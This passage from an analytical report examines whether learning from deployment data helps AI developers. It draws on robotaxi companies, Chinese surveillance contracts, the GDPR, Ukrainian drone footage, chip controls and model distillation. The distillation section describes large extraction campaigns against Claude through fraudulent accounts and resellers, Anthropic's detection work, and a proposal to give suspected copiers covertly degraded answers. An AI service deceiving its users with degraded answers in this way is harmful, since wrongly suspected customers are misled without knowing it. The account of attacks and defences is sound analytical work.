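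All 5.6 million miles in the study came from Waymo's safety drivers driving by hand. The researchers excluded every mile driven by the software to keep the quality of the data high. Tesla's customers cover 5.6 million miles with FSD in less than five hours, but Waymo could obtain this data without letting its software drive on a public road. The study therefore shows that data helps, but not that developers need permissive deployment to get it.

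The same applies to much of Tesla's data. Tesla says its manually driven fleet in the United States covers over 30 billion miles a year. Recordings of these trips show how people handle traffic, and Tesla could collect them even if it had never released FSD. That advantage comes from selling cars with cameras, although it also depends on permissive rules about what the cars may record.

Driverless cars also learn from other people's driving. When Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on the movements of surrounding road users, ten miles of observation were as useful as two to three miles of demonstration by Waymo's own drivers. All of the observations came from Waymo's sensors, so recordings from other vehicles could be less useful. But every developer's cars share the road with human drivers, so even a small fleet can observe many examples.

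### Uber and Cruise

Uber tested driverless technology with few restrictions, and one crash undid much of the programme. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company had refused to apply for a testing permit. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of them killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe.

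Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. It had also reduced the staff in each car from two to one, and the operator in this car was looking at a phone.

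These shortcuts saved money and made it easier to accumulate miles, but they had not made Uber the leader. The *New York Times* reported after the crash that Uber's cars in Arizona had struggled to average 13 miles between human interventions. Waymo's cars in California averaged about 5,600 miles. The companies tested on different roads and may have counted interventions differently, but those differences could hardly explain such a large gap.

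Arizona suspended Uber's tests, and the company stopped testing everywhere. It resumed on a small scale nine months later. In December 2020 it agreed to hand its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer, and to invest $400 million in Aurora.

Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, came much closer to success. In August 2023, California allowed both Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. By that autumn, Cruise had driven several million driverless miles and Waymo about seven million. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

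California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless service in every city and later admitted to submitting a false report to federal investigators. General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion, and moved what remained into its driver-assistance work.

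The accident was partly bad luck, since another driver caused the first collision, but Cruise was responsible for its response. If it had told regulators everything immediately, it might have lost months of service instead of the whole business. In the earlier calculation, an incident halved the permissive developer's deployment, but Cruise's driverless deployment fell to zero and never recovered. Its rivals could study the published findings and check how their own cars would behave with a person trapped underneath.

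A driverless car company's ability to learn therefore depends partly on permission to operate. A robotaxi company without a permit gets no fares and no new driving data from passenger trips, whereas a web company can often keep its product running while it argues with a regulator. In Cruise's case, one state's decision led to a national shutdown.

### What regulators are doing about Tesla

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, had four active investigations into Tesla's FSD and older Autopilot systems in May 2026, according to Reuters. One concerned dozens of cases in which cars using FSD ran red lights or turned into oncoming traffic. Another covered at least nine incidents in fog, glare or other poor visibility, including a fatal crash. A third examined whether Tesla's 2023 changes to Autopilot did enough to keep drivers attentive.

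NHTSA has taken two newer actions on Tesla's robotaxis, neither of which is a finding that the cars are defective. On 3 September, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, and NHTSA opened an audit the same day of the data behind the Cybercab's certification (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). In October, the agency began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The petition links to three videos, and the agency has yet to decide whether to investigate.

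A California judge also ruled in December 2025 that Tesla had marketed Autopilot deceptively, according to a letter published by Senator Markey's office. A jury awarded $243 million over a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida, and Tesla has appealed. The award is about 0.015% of Tesla's $1.6 trillion market value in May 2026. So far, harm has cost Tesla far less than it cost Cruise.

Waymo has had regulatory problems too. In December 2025 it recalled its software after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin. It kept its permits and continued to expand.

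A permissive approach may also limit where a company can gain driverless experience. Kothari notes that most of Tesla's robotaxis are in Texas and Florida, which restrict driverless cars less than other states. Reuters found that Tesla's California service was using a permit that requires a human driver. Waymo accepted California's conditions for driverless service, which gave it access to the state where it has driven 55% of its driverless miles.

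### Why Tesla's data may still win

Tesla's scale could matter most for very rare events. If a dangerous situation occurs once in 10 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars would have met it about 27 times by June 2026, while Tesla's supervised fleet would meet it about three times a day, on roads across the country. Tesla may be on the flat early part of an S-shaped learning curve, where extra data seem to achieve little until the software is good enough to drive alone. Tesla could then update millions of cars that customers have already bought.

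Tesla's recent growth makes this argument stronger than it was a year ago. In May 2026, Tesla had about 50 robotaxis in Austin, and by December it had more than 1,300 in total. Its driverless mileage more than doubled between late July and early September. Waymo opened its public driverless service in 2020 and did not report its first million driverless miles until 2023, while Tesla reached a million driverless miles about 14 months after its first supervised taxi rides. Cars with fewer sensors should also be cheaper to build, so Tesla could expand faster if cameras turn out to be enough.

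But the data have not produced results on the schedule that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted. In January 2026 he said driverless use would require 10 billion supervised miles. After the fleet passed that threshold, he expected to release driverless use for customers' cars no earlier than the fourth quarter. Former labellers told Reuters that the distance between interventions had not improved consistently, rising after some updates and falling after others. Their account predates most of the robotaxi expansion, so the software may have improved considerably since.

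Tesla also adopted some of the methods it had dismissed. Musk had criticised Waymo's reliance on local maps as costly and fragile. But according to the former employees, Tesla filmed the Austin service area for months before the launch, and labellers marked its signs, traffic lights and other features. The first cars had a monitor inside, and other monitors watched remotely. This preparation suggests that billions of miles of driving data from around the country were not enough on their own. Tesla's later expansion may depend partly on the same careful work.

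More data may not solve every problem either. Software trained on more data can learn to recognise an unfamiliar object, but it still lacks any information that the camera never captured. Waymo can also create many rare events in simulation or on a test track, so Tesla's advantage is greatest for situations that nobody has thought to simulate.

### What else separates the companies

Waymo had an early start and a wealthy parent, and either could explain much of its lead. It worked for 11 years before opening its driverless service to the public. An equally cautious start-up might have run out of money. Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen backed, had no scandal like Cruise's but closed in 2022 because its owners no longer wanted to fund it. Money alone was not enough, however, since Cruise failed despite General Motors' backing.

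The business models also differ. Waymo pays for its cars and for nearly every mile they drive. Tesla's customers buy the cars and can subscribe to FSD for $99 a month, so Tesla earns revenue while it collects data. It can therefore wait longer for its approach to work, and it would have reasons to sell driver assistance even if the data were worthless. Fleet size also depends on the choice of sensors. Cameras are cheap enough to put in every car Tesla sells, which gives it a large fleet but may limit what it can learn from the data.

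There are too few companies to separate these causes statistically. The record, at least up to December 2026, contradicts the claim that the developer with the most supervised miles will lead in driverless service. It also shows that a developer that loses permission to operate can lose everything it hoped to gain from moving quickly. It is less certain that Waymo's caution caused its success, and Tesla could still catch up. Tesla could make a better test possible by publishing its driverless mileage alongside its crashes for each city, as Waymo does.

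## Evidence from states: surveillance data, privacy law and war

Governments hold data that companies cannot collect themselves, and they decide what companies may do with data from other sources. A government that accepts few limits on surveillance could therefore help its AI developers by giving them data before they have any customers. China's facial-recognition industry offers the best test, because firms that work for the police get access to video from street cameras.

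### Police contracts in China

In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) asked whether this access helps a firm make products for other customers. A firm can train an algorithm to follow a person from one police camera to the next, then adapt it for shops that want to track their visitors. But police work occupies engineers, so a contract could reduce the firm's commercial output.

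The three economists identified 7,837 facial-recognition firms and looked for them in nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. In one contract from August 2018, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million images of faces. The economists measured each firm's output by counting the programs and major upgrades it registered with the government, and they used a neural network to sort these by intended customer.

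They could not observe how much video each firm received, so they estimated it from the number of high-resolution cameras per resident that local authorities had already bought. They called a police contract data-rich if it came from an area above the median, and data-scarce otherwise. They then calculated

effect of extra data = (rise in output after a data-rich contract) − (rise in output after a data-scarce contract)

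Every firm in the comparison had won a police contract. Comparing firms with and without contracts would have confused the value of data with the value of money, reputation and political connections. The method also controls for lasting differences between firms and for industry-wide trends.

The table shows the results for commercial programs, counted from each firm's first contract.

| Time since first contract | Rise after a data-scarce contract | Additional rise after a data-rich contract |
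|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 2 years | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| 3 years | 5.8 | 1.9 |

The extra 1.9 programs (plausible range 0.8 to 2.9) equal about 20% of what firms had produced before their contracts. Firms with data-rich contracts also produced 2.9 more programs for government customers, so their commercial gain did not come from doing less police work.

Several checks suggest that the data caused the gain. Before the contracts, output in the two groups followed similar trends. The result held when the economists left out contracts with Beijing and Shanghai, where political connections may be most valuable, and when they left out firms working for governments in their home province. It also held when they allowed for the value of the contract, the tasks it required and local income.

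Firms with data-rich contracts also wrote more software for storing and moving data, so they may have learned to handle large data sets as well as gaining better algorithms. Accounting for this hardly changed the estimate.

### What the Chinese result leaves open

This is the strongest evidence that a permissive state can help its firms. But output rose by 5.8 programs even after data-scarce contracts, so the additional data accounts for only about a quarter of the total rise after a data-rich contract.

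The government also did not assign contracts at random. Firms that won data-rich contracts were older, had more capital and had already written more software. The method accounts for these differences if their effects stay the same over time, but it could miss an advantage that appeared at the same time as the contract.

The software was also difficult to sort, and the neural network identified the intended customer correctly about 72% of the time. Because government software increased even more than commercial software, mislabelled police programs could have inflated the commercial result. Beraja and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the programs the network classified more confidently, and the result did not change.

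A count of programs is a poor measure of how well they work. The count included more of the demanding programs that recognise faces in video, which suggests some technical progress, but the economists did not test the programs' accuracy. They also compared areas within China, so they did not measure how Chinese firms would have done under stricter national privacy rules.

Facial recognition is an unusually favourable case, because the police had exactly the data firms needed. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes institutional and technical obstacles that kept Chinese agencies from sharing data efficiently with companies in other sectors. Street video would also do little to teach a language model to write software.

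Working with the police later hurt some of these firms badly. In October 2019, the US government restricted exports to Hikvision, Megvii, SenseTime and Yitu, citing their part in the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. The firms kept their data but lost easy access to American technology, including chips.

Firms might get some of the same benefit without mass surveillance. Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes' AI Innovation Advantage* reports that David Yang suggests Western governments treat access to their data as public infrastructure, like roads, while keeping basic privacy protections. Governments hold large amounts of data such as health records and satellite images.

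### European firms after the GDPR

Europe offers a test in the opposite direction, because its privacy law made personal data more expensive to hold. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union adopted in 2016 and began to enforce in May 2018, requires firms to secure personal data, record how they use it, report breaches and respond to requests for correction or deletion. Firms that fail to comply risk large fines.

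Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used records from a global cloud-computing provider to compare European firms with similar American ones between 2015 and 2021. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing than the comparison would predict, so they had about 12% less data for each unit of computing.

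The law raised the cost of data by an estimated 22%, but total production costs rose by only 0.6% for software firms, 0.2% for service firms and 0.1% for manufacturers. The increases were small because firms spent more than three times as much on computing as on data. The added costs still totaled about €18 billion a year across all European firms in these industries.

A firm can store less data without becoming less capable, for example by deleting old records that nobody used. Even if the missing 26% was as useful as the rest, the effect on quality depends on the learning curve. Quality would fall by about 9% with Wright's exponent for aircraft (b = 0.32), but by less than 1% with the exponent of roughly 0.03 implied by the Bing data.

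Demirer and colleagues did not measure innovation or the quality of firms' products. They also excluded multinational companies, and their data end before ChatGPT was released. The study is good evidence on how ordinary firms respond to a privacy law, but weak evidence on how one affects a leading AI developer.

Other research they review found larger effects on new products. Investment in technology ventures fell, and Janßen and colleagues estimated that the GDPR drove about a third of existing apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones. Some of those apps may have been poor or intrusive, but these findings suggest that a privacy law can discourage new firms even when it hardly raises the costs of established ones.

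The GDPR may also have protected firms that were already ahead. Demirer and colleagues found that the cost of data rose less for larger firms, and other researchers found that online advertising became more concentrated. Both findings fit Hagiu and Wright's result that privacy rules can hurt the firm that is behind.

Europe's privacy law does not explain why Europe has so few frontier AI developers. It also applies to American companies when they serve people in Europe, although those companies can learn more freely from users elsewhere. Europe also lacks money and computing power. American AI firms attracted 75% of all AI investment in 2025 (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026, *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*).

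### Privacy rules and safety rules

The GDPR governs personal data, not an AI system's ability to help someone design a weapon or break into a computer network. A developer could comply with it fully and still release a dangerous model, or could test a model for months and then train on every conversation its users allowed it to use.

Research on the GDPR cannot show how much a developer would lose by testing its models more carefully, because privacy rules reduce feedback while safety tests delay it.

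Privacy regulators sometimes cause delays. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023. Meta postponed training its models on Europeans' public posts in June 2024, after regulators objected, and started in May 2025. Both companies could still collect data in other countries, so each temporarily lost part of its feedback but could keep learning from the rest.

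### What Ukraine learns from its drones

War produces feedback under conditions that no company could reproduce. More than 9,000 Ukrainian drones are in the air collecting video, according to Euromaidan Press's *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*. The footage shows how vehicles look under camouflage, how soldiers try to escape an attack, and how enemy equipment changes.

Electronic warfare, such as jamming that cuts the radio link between drone and pilot, causes most drone mission failures. If software can follow the target by itself, the drone can finish its attack without the link. Such software needs many labelled examples of targets filmed from the air.

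Ukraine has organised these examples on a platform called Avengers Labs. In *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, the Ministry of Defence describes a collection of 5 million labelled frames, most of them from DELTA, the army's system for managing battlefield information. A model trained on it scans more than 100,000 video streams a month and, according to the ministry, detects 70% of enemy targets in real time.

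That system is useful to an army that cannot watch every stream. But the ministry reports no false-alarm rate and no comparison with a model trained on other footage, so the 70% figure does not show how much the battlefield data contributed.

A second platform, the Brave1 Dataroom, helps companies build drones that intercept other drones. *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) reported on it in January. By June, more than 100 Ukrainian companies had access, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. The ministry says real data make the companies' algorithms significantly more accurate, but again gives no figures.

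### How allies gained access

In March 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, announced that allied countries could train models on the data too. Britain signed an agreement on 24 August. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that in September the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the data, especially drones that keep working when communications or satellite navigation fail. *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026) announced a similar agreement for Denmark's military on 18 November.

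Private companies have also obtained Ukrainian footage. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that Enabled Intelligence plans to train models on 500,000 hours of it.

So far, there is much more evidence of access to the data than of results from it. Three days after the British agreement, a defence source told Janes (2026) that Britain was still "considering" using the data to identify targets and support decisions. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* describes a British pilot project that combines Ukrainian data with British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that guard military bases. The government hopes to use the same technology at airports and prisons.

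Ukraine closely controls what its partners can take. Partners can train and test models on the platform but cannot download the footage, and Ukraine removes identifying details and delays release to protect its soldiers. Steckler and Winter-Levy point out that the defence ministry can also change or withdraw permission. In the learning-curve illustration, Ukraine sets a separate s for each ally.

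In return, Ukraine gets support, including a British promise of help from universities, researchers and technology companies. Denmark and Britain gain some of the benefit of combat experience without fighting the war or loosening their own rules on weapons. A cautious AI developer could similarly buy access to what a more permissive one has learned, if the other had reason to sell. Ukraine needs its allies' help, but an AI company has little reason to help a competitor.

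### Whether battlefield learning transfers

The data lose value quickly. According to CEPA's *Ukraine's World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business*, innovation cycles at the front last months or sometimes weeks. Footage released late could therefore be much less useful to an ally trying to counter the newest Russian equipment. Continuing access is more useful than a single copy, which gives partners a reason to maintain the relationship.

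Learning from one task may also help little with another. A developer of drones for Ukraine's National Guard, who uses the name Jack, told Euromaidan Press that spotting an attack drone from far away is a different problem from tracking a small one at 200 metres. Daylight and thermal cameras also need separate training. A second developer said properly labelled data were scarcer than raw footage and mattered more than model quality. But Merlin Hipp, whose German company trained its system on millions of videos, credited both the volume of data and consistent training.

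Combat data from one war may not suit another. Steckler and Winter-Levy argue that American and Israeli combat data cannot replace Ukraine's, because they come mostly from overhead surveillance and operations against weaker opponents. By the same reasoning, Ukraine's data may be a poor substitute for experience of a war at sea. SCSP's *Adaptation War* (2025) recommends that the US create "translation mechanisms" to adapt Ukraine's lessons to the Pacific. *Translating Ukraine Lessons*, from the Australian Army's research centre, also calls for more analysis of which lessons apply there.

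Some skills probably transfer better than the images do. Engineers who know how to collect footage, label it and update a drone's software within weeks could do the same in another war, but they would still need new data.

### Whether fewer checks help an army learn

Ruzic (2026) argues in *Constraint Breeds Lethality* that armies learn faster when they tolerate more risk. Western weapons programmes typically take five to ten years from concept to use and go through several rounds of review. The Russian company that makes the Lancet, an attack drone costing about $30,000 to $35,000, responds to complaints from the front within weeks.

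The constraints in Ruzic's title are sanctions and shortages, which forced Russia to build cheap weapons and improve them in combat. He also says that Russia's ethical oversight is minimal and that people do not meaningfully review the targets its software selects, which supports the view that data flywheels reward developers with fewer safety constraints.

His evidence does not isolate the effect of oversight. Russia claimed in 2024 that 77.7% of Lancets hit their targets, but it had a reason to exaggerate. Even if the figure is right, the Lancet could have improved because its engineers were in direct contact with its users, because it was cheap enough to change often, or because Russia was at war. None of these requires software to choose targets without human review.

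Comparing Russia and Ukraine also suggests that organisation matters. Russia had plenty of combat and few checks but could not make full use of what it recorded. Analysts told Euromaidan Press that Russia lagged in combining its battlefield data, partly because it had no equivalent of DELTA and had relied on Western servers.

Ruzic doubts that other countries can match Ukraine's speed in peacetime. That speed depends on public donations, volunteers and a willingness to accept danger, all of which exist because the country is fighting for survival. Other armies could copy parts of Ukraine's approach, such as placing engineers with the units that use their products.

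### China's limits on AI products

Having few limits on state surveillance does not seem to be enough to produce the best AI. China has few such limits and became a leader in facial recognition, but in November 2026 Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked three American models (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon) at the top of its overall index. Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, which are some months behind the top American models.

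China is also less permissive toward AI companies than toward its police. Since August 2023, companies offering chatbots to the Chinese public have had to follow rules on training data and political content, and many have to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until the end of August, a delay of more than five months. The constrained developer in the opening example faces a similar delay.

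China restricts businesses' use of facial recognition far more than police use. Rules that took effect in June 2025 require businesses to offer people another way to identify themselves, and to register with the authorities once they store facial data on 100,000 people. In November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system.

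Some of China's rules protect the government from criticism and do little to prevent accidents or misuse. They can still reduce feedback, because a chatbot that avoids political subjects gets less user data on them.

A democratic government can also want fewer limits on AI use than a company does, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. Ranking countries from permissive to constrained would hide such differences within a country.

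It is also unclear whether Chinese developers have more useful data for language models than American developers do. Chinese developers have an enormous home market where the leading American chatbots are not officially available, but American developers serve people in most other countries, in many languages and professions. China's surveillance does little to change this comparison.

### Computing power as the tighter limit

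Chinese developers are short of computing power. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the US had about 75% of the performance of the AI supercomputers in their data set, and China had 15%. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese developers could still rent such chips in data centres elsewhere, because the chips never entered China. A new rule restricts this remote access. From 19 November, advanced chips need a licence if they go into data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*).

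The effect could be large. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas data centres. This is a forecast, and a company that wants the rule relaxed has a reason to stress the damage. Even so, the predicted delay is much longer than any that anyone has traced to a shortage of user data.

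Demirer and colleagues' work suggests why more data cannot easily make up for missing chips. They found that data and computing are strong complements, which means that a firm needs both and cannot readily replace one with the other. Their estimate for software firms and their average split of spending, 23% on data and 77% on computing, give roughly this formula:

output = (0.23 · D^(−1.27) + 0.77 · C^(−1.27))^(−1/1.27)

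Here D is data and C is computing, both relative to what the firm has now, so output starts at 1. Doubling computing alone raises output by about 60%. Doubling data alone raises it by 12%, and unlimited data would raise it by only about 23%.

These figures describe ordinary users of cloud computing, so they illustrate the point but are not an estimate for AI developers. Waymo's study of driving models is consistent with them, since it found that making the best use of extra computing power also required more data. A developer that cannot afford to process its data gains little from collecting more.

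Chinese developers have partly made up for the chip shortage with efficient training methods, domestic chips and distillation of American models. Without these, the gap between the two countries might be wider. The gap also reflects American developers' greater investment and strong hold on talent, and a comparison of two countries cannot separate these causes from the chip shortage.

The new licence rule could provide better evidence, because it reduces Chinese developers' computing power without directly changing how much data they have. If their releases slow while domestic use of their models keeps growing, computing power probably limits them more than data does. By early December, the rule had been in force for little more than two weeks, and developers may have trained their next models before it took effect.

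## How quickly rivals copy what a deployed AI model has learned

A developer that learns a lot from its users gains little advantage over its rivals if they can soon copy what it learned. Chip companies could use about 30% of one another's experience. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI developers, but what one developer learns can reach its rivals in several ways.

| Route | Raw feedback | Trained behaviour | Ideas |
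|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation from a public service | No | Part of it | Few |
| Open weights | No | All of it | Some |
| Published methods | No | No | Yes |
| Staff moves | No, unless someone takes it | No | Yes, including what failed |
| Purchase of data | Yes | No | Few |

Open weights are the numerical settings of a trained model, which some developers publish for anyone to download. They contain whatever the model learned from feedback, but not the feedback itself. Rivals get even less from published methods. Meta and Cursor have both described how they train on users' reactions, and rivals can learn the method from these descriptions, but they don't gain the users whose reactions it requires.

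Ideas can spread quickly, though. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers built their own within months. But leading developers also copy ideas and hire staff from others, so copying and hiring narrow the gap less than they would if only followers did them.

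Rivals can get some raw feedback for free because users post their conversations online. A rival with enough money can also buy the company that holds the data. In April 2026, SpaceX obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. That price also covers Cursor's staff, software and customers, so it doesn't show what the data alone are worth.

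### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a stronger model (the teacher), keeps the best answers and trains its own model (the student) to give similar ones. The teacher can also write practice tasks or grade the student's attempts. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions.

If a teacher model has learned from users' complaints to avoid a mistake, its answers will usually reflect that. A student model trained on those answers can learn the correction without its developer seeing the complaints, but only if the developer asks the teacher questions that would previously have led to the mistake.

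Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, describe the quality of a copy with this formula:

g(n) = q_max − k / n^t

Here n is the amount of text the copier buys from the teacher, and k and t are positive constants, with t below 1. The ceiling, q_max, is assumed to be lower than the teacher's quality. Suppose the teacher's quality is 100, the ceiling is 90, k is 60 and t is 0.3. One unit of text gives a copy with a quality of 30, 10 units give about 60, and 1,000 units give about 82. Each tenfold increase in text halves the distance to the ceiling.

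On these assumptions, a rival can get close to the leader by copying it, but cannot overtake it without something the leader lacks, such as the rival's own research or users.

### What a copy learns well and badly

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023) tested an early hope that small open models could match ChatGPT by imitating it. The researchers trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best copies' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the training didn't improve scores on tests of knowledge, programming and problem solving, and it lowered some of them. The copies had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its accuracy.

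Copying a single skill worked much better than copying ChatGPT broadly. A model trained on about 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote about facts in Wikipedia came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on such questions. Starting with a better base model helped far more than adding more copied text.

Base models have improved greatly since then, and developers can now copy a teacher model's reasoning as well as its answers. The table shows scores that Epoch AI collected for DeepSeek's R1 and for versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 trained on R1's output. AIME and MATH are mathematics tests, and GPQA covers graduate-level science.

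| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came fairly close to R1 on all three tests. The smallest did well on MATH, but its GPQA score was only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. Some of the students' ability came from Qwen's earlier training.

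Newer experiments confirm that how well distillation works depends on the student model and the task. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a model with 3 billion parameters learned from solutions written by GPT, Claude or Gemini. Its score on school-level mathematics rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. On the harder MATH test, it reached only 12% to 16%, compared with 11% when trained on only questions and final answers. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that students trained to copy a teacher's reasoning usually became worse at mathematics.

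Skill at long tasks is especially hard to copy. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that training a student model to imitate a teacher trained by reinforcement learning works badly on tasks with many steps. Examples of successful work contain few mistakes, so the student learns little about recovering from its own. The student's benchmark scores may still approach the teacher's. In *Interaction Scaling* (2026), a teacher completed 20 of 44 unfamiliar tasks, while its student completed 9 in one run and 11 in another.

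This weakness helps a developer with a flywheel, because real use produces many failures that a model can learn to recover from. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust than open ones with similar benchmark scores, and that reinforcement learning has made access to real uses more important. If so, benchmarks understate how much of its advantage a developer keeps when rivals copy its model.

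Hiding a model's reasoning makes copying harder but doesn't prevent it. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found that student models could learn well from a leading model's actions alone. Customers usually need to see what an agent did, so its developer can't hide everything.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said others had been distilling its models. Google cited one campaign of 100,000 queries to Gemini, Lawfare reports. OpenAI told members of a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to copy American models using new, disguised methods, according to Defense One (2026).

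Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detail. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The exchanges focused on programming, reasoning and the use of software tools. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it says the companies got access through resellers. It identified the companies from network addresses and account records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

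When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A rival can therefore start collecting a new model's outputs within a day of its release, although training on them takes longer.

Anthropic later accused Alibaba of an even larger campaign. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused these four companies and two others, StepFun and Z.AI, of distillation. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies consider distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the companies build models. The agencies also said that DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training left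 out the cost of distilled data.

China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. It said distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Chen and Li's newspaper, the state-run Global Times, objected that the agencies had provided no evidence.

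AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records. They confirm that Chinese researchers commonly train models on the outputs of US ones. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from o1 into 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model. Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a similar way.

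These documents do not show how much distillation contributed to the best Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason they had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, acknowledged after the April announcements that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any company's work.

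Epoch AI's rough estimate, which lies between these views, is that distillation may let a developer match a model that used several times as much computing power, but probably not ten times as much. Collecting enough text is not the main obstacle, because about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

### How companies and governments responded

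Anthropic built tools to detect copying, tightened identity checks and shared warning signs with other developers. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training rival models. According to Just Security, uncertainty about antitrust law has limited what American companies tell one another.

The defences seem to have some effect. The Business Times reports that Z.AI failed to release GLM-5.5 in November as planned, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to one person familiar with the matter. But copiers can also switch to another developer's model. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* describes Chinese developers turning to Gemini after Anthropic and OpenAI made copying harder. A developer's defences therefore only partly protect its lead if a rival's similarly good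 model is easier to copy.

The US government has moved more slowly. In April, the White House promised to share information with companies and consider penalties, and a House committee advanced a bill that would authorise sanctions. American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in July but got no concrete commitments. In September, the security agencies suggested that companies give suspected copiers subtly altered answers without telling them. The Next Web points out that a customer wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers and never know.

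Stopping all copying could also hurt customers. In Sen and colleagues' model, a large enough penalty prevents distillation if the leader can reliably detect it, but the leader then faces less competition and can charge more. If detection is unreliable, the leader can instead sell its own cheaper, distilled model, which leaves copiers with less to gain and preserves more competition.

### How far open-weight models lag

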